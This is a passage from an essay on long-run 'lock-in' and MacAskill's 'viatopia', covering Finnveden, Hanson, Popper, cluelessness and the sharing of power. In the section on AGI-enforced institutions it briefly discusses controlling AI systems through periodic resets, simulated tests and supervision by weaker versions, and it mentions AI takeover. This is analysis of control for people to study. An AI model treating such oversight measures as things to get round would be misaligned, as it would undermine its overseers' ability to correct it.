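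The philosopher Toby Ord's earlier definition required important features of civilisation to be almost impossible to change. That leaves out a dictator who could give up power at any time but never will. Under the newer definition, the dictator's rule counts as locked in because all that matters is how likely it is to last. A society could also be locked into an endless cycle of booms and slumps, which would be an attractor but not a fixed state.

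Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of lock-in fails to distinguish a rash decision from a wise one. A society that had debated its values for ten thousand years and was unlikely to change its mind would count as locked in just as much as one that had obeyed its first tyrant.

### Institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence

States have often tried to last forever, but their founders die, their successors disagree and their neighbours invade. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove most of these causes of change. They argue that this would be feasible, but say much less about how likely it is.

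An institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written laws leave gaps, but an institution could store whole AI minds and ask them how the founders would have wanted to handle a new case. Copying protects this information from accidental damage. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of corruption in a year, independently of the others, and the institution restores all copies to the majority version annually. A single copy would be corrupted about once a century, a majority of three copies about once in 3,400 years, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million years. The institution would keep the copies far apart so that no single earthquake could destroy them all.

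The institution would then need AI systems that faithfully pursued these goals. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that advanced AI is currently harder to control than people are. They expect researchers to solve a limited version of the problem eventually, partly because a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods. Even faithful systems might change as they learned about the world. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, test them in simulated situations, and have less experienced versions supervise more experienced ones.

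Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it already had overwhelming military and economic power, loyal AI systems could watch for anyone building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation.

The proposal is clever, but its reliability is hard to judge. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must have a yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million. Experience can't establish a rate that low. Even 2,000 years without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about 0.15%. The case therefore rests on engineering arguments about machines that do not yet exist. Copying also gives no protection against a flaw in the original, because nine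 identical AI systems that all misread an unusual situation in the same way would all vote for the same wrong answer.

### Control of values and control of outcomes

Such an institution could ignore fashions, music and most of people's private lives. According to Finnveden and colleagues, it might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an equally powerful institution, or escaping into space. Preventing only these outcomes resembles partial control of a chaotic system. The institution would still need to control outcomes at the boundary of what it allowed, because a single successful rebellion could end its rule. Its opponents would search for weaknesses, so it couldn't know the largest disturbance it would face.

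Some enforced values would determine more of the future than others. A rule that people must make major decisions democratically allows many different societies, depending on how people vote, while a rule that everyone must follow a particular religion's rites allows much less variation. Fixing values therefore gives control over some features of the future and only influence over the rest.

Old values may also give no clear answer in new circumstances. For example, the founders of a democracy may never have considered whether a thousand copies of one digital mind should have a thousand votes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start several fresh copies of its original AI, explain the case to each in a different order, and compare their answers. If the copies disagreed, it could choose a safe compromise and prevent its systems from investigating the question further.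 An institution that feared any change in its values might have to halt philosophy, and perhaps technological progress too, so its control could expand from a few dangerous acts to what people are allowed to find out.

### MacAskill's other mechanisms

MacAskill adds several ways people might gain lasting power over the future. They could live indefinitely, as biological people or as digital copies. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. People could design their successors to share their values, so a dictator would not need to police them. They might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

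Other developments would reduce the disruptions that have ended past regimes. Once people had invented every important technology, no new one could upset the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, a permanent advantage for defenders over attackers would keep territory divided as it was. If that advantage applied to whole star systems, the first groups to settle them might keep them indefinitely. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, so this part of MacAskill's argument depends on military technology eventually reaching a stable end point.

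The role of ageing is also uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks replacing dead leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. But they also report an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so immortality would do little to prolong their rule without the other mechanisms.

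A government might not need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a regime that can keep power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Even if the regime had a 10% chance of failing in each period, it would have about a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. That total depends mostly on the assumption that the periods keep doubling, since 17 periods of 10 years would last only 170 years.

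MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average, and its expected value could fall by this much without anything becoming fully locked in. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, with equal probability. A one in three chance of an event that settles which it will be would reduce the expected variance by a third. So would an event that was certain to happen but only moved the chance of a good future to either 79% or 21%.

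MacAskill's figure is also a personal judgement, not derived from a model. It relies on AGI arriving this century and then speeding up technological change. Others who take lock-in seriously have been less confident about the argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls his own earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Uncertainty can also fall without anyone steering, as when a tossed coin lands and settles a result that nobody chose.

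### Hanson's scepticism

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people greatly overestimate their power over the distant future. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, he imagines someone a thousand years ago who knew an industrial revolution was coming. That person might have helped their family or perhaps their nation, but would have struggled to change the course of civilisation. Anyone who claims to have much more influence today must explain why the present is so unusual.

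*Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* compares humanity to a swimmer clinging to a log in a fast river at night. The swimmer can't choose a different river and should instead look for nearby rocks to swim around. Hanson claims that today's world is almost the same as it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

Whether present choices can fix the long-run future depends on the level of detail, and nobody can rerun history to check. Ancient people's choices certainly affected who is alive today, because a slight change in when two people meet changes which children are born. But those choices may have made little difference to whether people eventually invented steam engines. The founders of major religions seem to be exceptions, since their teachings still affect billions of people. But thousands of other preachers left no trace, and even the successful ones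 did not control where their influence led. They would probably object to much of what later followers did in their name.

Hanson makes a good point about the burden of proof. MacAskill tries to meet that burden by citing specific technologies that earlier generations lacked, which is the right kind of answer. If none of them works as he expects, the past is the better guide. Hanson also argues that people who can't influence the next era are even less likely to influence later ones. This is true if the eras keep changing, but if the next one were permanent, influencing it would be enough.

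A related objection is that "improving the distant future" gives people no clear task. The main threats to survival, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war, are fairly well known, and it is obvious what success against them would mean, but a reform that improves one possible future may make another worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to design the society of the year 10,000. It is less serious for narrower aims, such as stopping one person from using AI to seize a country, which are about as concrete as preventing a pandemic. The movement to abolish slavery had lasting effects, and its members worked mainly to change the laws of their own time.

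### Cluelessness about remote effects

Even a permanent effect is useless for steering if nobody can tell whether it will be good or bad, as the philosopher James Lenman argued in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Sparing her seems kind, but the remote consequences are far larger than any the bandit could foresee. Since many ordinary actions affect who is born, Lenman concluded that people have hardly any idea which actions have the best consequences overall.

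In "Cluelessness" (2016), Hilary Greaves replied that this is often harmless. There is no more reason to expect helping a stranger across the road to lead to a future tyrant than to prevent one, so the unknown effects can cancel out in the calculation, leaving the foreseeable benefit to the stranger. Greaves thought the problem was harder when there were specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects. Giving out malaria nets, for example, saves children's lives but may also change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in many ways. There is no reason to think these effects balance exactly.

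A system with a few permanent end states reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. The agent no longer has to trace every consequence of an action, but must still know which end state the action favours. Suppose a treaty gives one alliance control over the most dangerous weapons. The treaty might prevent a war that would kill everyone, but it might also give the alliance enough unchallenged power to lock in a tyranny. If the possible good and harm are equally large and an adviser is 51% sure that the treaty does more good than harm, the treaty's expected benefit is 2% of what it would be if she were certain, and at 50% it is zero.

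In Tarsney's model, a billion years multiplied by 2% is still an enormous number, so even 51% confidence about the direction of an action's effect could justify acting. But a possibility nobody has thought of could lower that confidence to 49%, and the same calculation would then support doing the opposite.

### The Choice Transition

People may become better at steering the long-run future. *The Choice Transition*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, describes how deliberate steering could become the main force in history. Physics once explained most of what happened on Earth, but biological evolution and then human culture became more useful explanations. Nobody planned either change. People can look ahead, but so far they have done so mostly for projects such as buildings and vaccination campaigns.

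Cotton-Barratt and Douglas identify three barriers to steering on a larger scale. People have a limited understanding of how their actions affect the long run, and many care more about the near future. Even people who want the same thing often fail to work together because of conflict, bad incentives or political capture. Much of history therefore comes from forces that nobody chose, such as arms races and markets. One example they give is factory farming, which many people find repugnant but which grew out of millions of separate decisions to buy meat.

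They think the balance would change if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition could foresee and shape new forces, could coordinate, and cared about the long term. It could then decide which new forces to allow, and might keep that power forever. It would not need to be omnipotent or have a single ruler. A well-informed democracy could qualify if its citizens could recognise dangerous developments early and agree on how to stop them.

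AI could help overcome each barrier. It might improve forecasts, or negotiate agreements for people too busy or too suspicious to do so themselves. It could also concentrate power in a few hands, or become the steering agent itself. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas recognise that fierce competition between companies run by AI, like the evolution that Bostrom feared, could instead leave less scope for deliberate steering than there is now.

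Cotton-Barratt and Douglas guess that such a transition is very likely to happen eventually, but they may underestimate how hard the first requirement is to meet. Popper's argument about future inventions applies to it, and those inventions would include the agent's own tools for foresight. A democracy with excellent forecasting software, for example, would have to predict how citizens, companies and rival states would behave once they had the same software. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas concede that foresight and coordination might never catch up with the world's growing complexity.

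## Aiming for an intermediate state instead of a final one

A democracy that became able to steer the distant future would still have to choose where to steer it. It could aim for a final state, such as an ideal society designed in full, or for an intermediate state from which people who know more would choose the final one. Aiming for an intermediate state seems to need less foresight, but somebody has to judge which intermediate states lead to good futures and keep the choice open in the meantime.

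### Blueprints and repairs

*Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reprints, for software engineers, a 1940 lecture called "Ideal and Reality in Society", in which Popper argued against social blueprints. He began with his opponents' best argument, which was that rational action needs an aim and an intermediate aim is rational only if it serves the final one, so politicians must settle on their ideal state before they do anything else.

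Popper replied that rebuilding a whole society takes so long that people's ideals will change along the way. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new ideal. The planners also need strong central power. Because their project disrupts so many lives, they have to ignore most complaints, including those that would have revealed their mistakes.

Popper's alternative was *piecemeal engineering*, looking for the worst and most urgent evils and fighting them by changing one institution at a time. People who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that unemployment is bad. If a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is limited and the government can adjust it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought changing many institutions at once makes it too hard to tell which change caused which effect.

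### The long reflection

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, recalls the *long reflection*, an idea he and Toby Ord had promoted earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the best society would be. MacAskill once imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on this, a short time if civilisation went on to last for billions of years.

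People would not need to know the ideal society in advance, but they would need to know how to make civilisation safe and which actions are irreversible, and they would have to stop anyone from taking those actions too soon. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports the objection that it may be impossible to make civilisation safe before the reflection takes place. Removing nearly all risk of catastrophe would probably require large, irreversible decisions about global government and the settlement of space, which are among the decisions the reflection was meant to discuss.

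### What viatopia contains

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general target called *viatopia*. This is a stage at which society is on track for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He proposes it as a goal for the period when companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.

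MacAskill bases part of his description of the intermediate state on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's equivalents for a whole society are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also includes conditions that help a society choose well. Many futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to examine their values, and better arguments should tend to win. These arrangements should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

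A footnote defines viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50, where a guaranteed "best feasible" future is worth 100. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged today by a very well-informed observer. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of a worthless one would qualify. So would a society with a 75% chance of the best feasible future and a 25% chance of one as bad as the best is good, worth −100. The phrase "on track" suggests better odds than these. For people who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale, MacAskill offers another version, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of a terrible one. That version seems closer to what most people would want from an intermediate state.

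MacAskill rejects utopian planning because thinkers since Plato have described ideal societies that later generations found repellent, and he expects today's ideals to fare no better. He has more sympathy for piecemeal repair but compares it to always stepping uphill, which may lead to the top of a low hill when a much higher one is nearby. He also thinks piecemeal repair gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to prepare.

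The last criticism is only partly fair to Popper, who did have a rule for setting priorities, which was to start with the worst and most urgent suffering. In February 2026, MacAskill discussed viatopia on a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and the host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem too. The two approaches differ more clearly over decisions that hurt nobody for a long time. Popper's rule gives little reason to worry now about who will own other star systems, but a bad decision about that could be permanent.

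| Target | What planners must know | What they must control |
|---|---|---|
| Specified utopia | The best final society and a route to it | Most institutions, until the work is complete |
| Piecemeal repair | Which present evils are worst and what reduces them | One institution at a time |
| Long reflection | How to make civilisation safe and which actions are irreversible | Anyone able to take an irreversible step |
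| Viatopia | Which conditions make a near-best future likely | Enough to create and protect those conditions |

### Whether viatopia needs less foresight

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. If they aren't, changing the target achieves nothing.

One answer is that different goals often require the same preparation. A teenager who can't decide whether to become a vet or a surveyor will need mathematics for either. People also have experience of some of the conditions on MacAskill's list, whereas nobody has lived in a utopia. For example, people have seen what happens to countries with and without open debate.

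Things that are useful for any purpose are also useful for bad ones. Advanced technology and good coordination would help a tyranny, and stability would preserve it. A planner therefore has to predict how these conditions will work together and in what order they should arrive. Feedback is also poor. A government can find out within a few years whether an insurance scheme works, but nobody could live long enough to check whether a society had been on track for a near-best future. Aiming for viatopia requires less knowledge of what is ultimately good, but it still requires long-range predictions of cause and effect, which are also hard to make accurately.

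Wiblin asked whether the idea was close to vacuous, since everyone would like to be in a position that leads to a good future. MacAskill replied that it was deliberately a framework but had practical consequences. A utopian might build an AI devoted to a favourite moral theory and hand over control to it. Someone who only fixed immediate problems might rush to build AI for its medical benefits. A person aiming for viatopia would reject the first plan, and might accept slower medical progress to lower the risk of locking in a bad future.

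### The price of waiting

Suppose a civilisation must choose between two plans for the long run, such as settling other stars and staying on Earth. Each plan is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, independently of the other. Choosing now yields 50 on average. If people wait until they know what both plans are worth, they get 100 unless both are worthless, which has a one in four chance of happening. Waiting therefore yields 75 on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 25.

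Delay may also let something else decide. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that, while people deliberate, a war or a coup brings about a future worth $w$ that nobody chose. The highest price worth paying in advance for the chance to wait is then

$$c = 75(1-q) + wq - 50$$

This amount falls to zero when $q$ reaches one in three if the unchosen future is worth nothing, or one in seven if it is a tyranny worth −100. In the last column of the table, the unchosen future is worth nothing but reflection is unreliable, so each verdict on a plan has only a 60% chance of being right.

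| Chance of an unchosen future | Highest price if it is worth 0 | Highest price if it is worth −100 | Highest price if it is worth 0 and reflection is unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 10% | 17.5 | 7.5 | Not worth waiting |
| 20% | 10 | Not worth waiting | Not worth waiting |
| 30% | 2.5 | Not worth waiting | Not worth waiting |

The longer the delay, the lower the yearly risk has to be. To keep the total risk below one in three over 10,000 years, the yearly risk must stay below about one in 25,000, while over ten years it could be as high as 4%. MacAskill now says that the period of reflection might not need to last long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. That would make waiting much less risky, provided people had good reason to trust the AI's conclusions.

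The benefit of each extra option shrinks more slowly when good futures are rare. With the even odds above, keeping a third plan open would raise the value of waiting from 75 to 87.5, but a tenth would add only 0.1. If just one plan in a hundred were good, the tenth would add about 0.9, nearly as much as the first. MacAskill believes the best futures are a narrow target, which gives him a stronger reason to keep many options open.

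The example treats the harm of waiting as a number to subtract from a total, but that harm would fall on particular people. If delaying a technology means that some patients die before a cure arrives, they lose their lives so that later generations can choose better. Popper said that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. Someone who agrees with him would limit how much harm waiting may cause, however large the expected gain.

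### Disagreement and trade

The calculation assumes that people can recognise the better plan when they have had time to think. Wei Dai, another reader of the essay, doubts this. He says that people disagree about which arguments are good, and that most lack the ability or the philosophical training to examine their values well. He thinks AI may make this worse, and that solving the problem would require a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about such questions, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

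MacAskill shares some of this pessimism. He told 80,000 Hours that people might never agree on what is best, even after long reflection, and that many who accept a moral argument do nothing about it. He therefore puts more hope in compromise. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy lives and another mainly wants to protect the Earth. If the first group takes the distant resources and the second the nearby ones, each might get 99.99% of what it wants.

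Such bargains work because the groups want different things. They are much harder when two groups both want all the resources they can get. For example, each group might want to create a kind of happiness that the other thinks is nearly worthless. An even split would give each group only about half of what it wants. Trade also rewards threats. If animal lovers pay farmers to close cruel farms, someone may open an even crueller one to be paid to close it. MacAskill calls this kind of extortion his biggest worry about a future based on trade and widely shared power.

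### Markets and experiments

A reader named Simon suggested that ordinary institutions might be enough. Governments would prevent monopolies, including a monopoly on superintelligence, and tax activities that harm others. People's choices in the market would then shape the future, with nobody designing it. He cited economic theorems that, he said, show that markets without such failures maximise social welfare.

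Ord replied that the theorems show less than this. The first shows that the result is *efficient*, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world where one person owns everything and eight billion own nothing can be efficient, because any gift to the poor would leave the owner with less. The second shows that markets can reach any efficient result, including the fairest, but only after a suitable redistribution of wealth, which might have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. His proposal therefore depends on a government that can tax the owners of superintelligent machines, which leaves questions about power open.

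Simon also suggested encouraging many kinds of civilisation and arranging matters so that the ones whose people live well tend to spread. MacAskill mentions a similar idea, Nozick's framework of communities that people can freely join and leave, as one possible form of viatopia. These proposals are more ways of specifying viatopia than rivals to it. But someone would have to stop one community from conquering the rest and make sure that a community's success depended on how well its people lived. Competition alone does not ensure that the communities where people live well succeed, as Bostrom's argument about evolution shows.

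### Enforcement

In 2021 Robin Hanson objected that a long reflection would need far more control than its supporters admit. Irreversible change is common, because many small, related choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically undo. Preventing nuclear war or engineered plagues might require only limited agreements, but preventing all irreversible change for centuries would require a powerful world government. People might also come to prefer the static society they had grown up in, and if ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

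This is a strong objection to a ban on all irreversible change, but a weaker one to a short list of prohibited acts. A viatopia that only prevented coups and catastrophic weapons would resemble partial control, in which a controller prevents a few outcomes but doesn't otherwise determine the system's path. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, governments left existing claims to the continent unsettled and agreed to make no new ones while the treaty is in force. They rely on inspecting one another's bases rather than on a police force. However, they had little to gain by cheating, whereas a government that broke an agreement about superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage.

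Forethought's list of ways to keep options open includes preventing autocracy, slowing very rapid improvement in AI, and making commitments explicitly temporary. An expiry date makes a bad arrangement easier to abandon, but governments can renew the arrangement. Prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax in Britain in 1842 for three years, and governments have renewed it ever since.

### Who runs the intermediate state

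Mathers also noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power. In the interview a month later, MacAskill said that how widely power is shared, and who shares it, are among the main questions about any viatopia. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer one actor, or very few, to be in charge while dangerous technologies arrive. If each of 40 independent groups had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during the wait, the total risk would be about one in three. In the earlier example, that risk would make waiting pointless even if waiting had no other drawbacks.

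MacAskill nevertheless favours sharing power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, even after reflecting on them, and the people who win absolute power are often unusually cruel. Rulers whom nobody dares to contradict also have less reason to examine their beliefs. According to Wiblin's summary, he thinks a coalition of democracies would develop superintelligence more safely than any single country, because its members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. If five members each had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000. In practice the risks are linked, since the same crisis or technology could undermine several democracies at once.

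Wiblin compared viatopia to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the analogy. The Americans who met in 1787 agreed on a procedure for making and changing laws, which left later generations free to experiment. But the delegates also chose who would take part. Their constitution gave slave states extra seats in Congress by counting three-fifths of the people enslaved there, who could not vote. It also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and prohibited any amendment to bring that date forward. Americans used the amendment procedure to abolish slavery in 1865, but only after a civil war.
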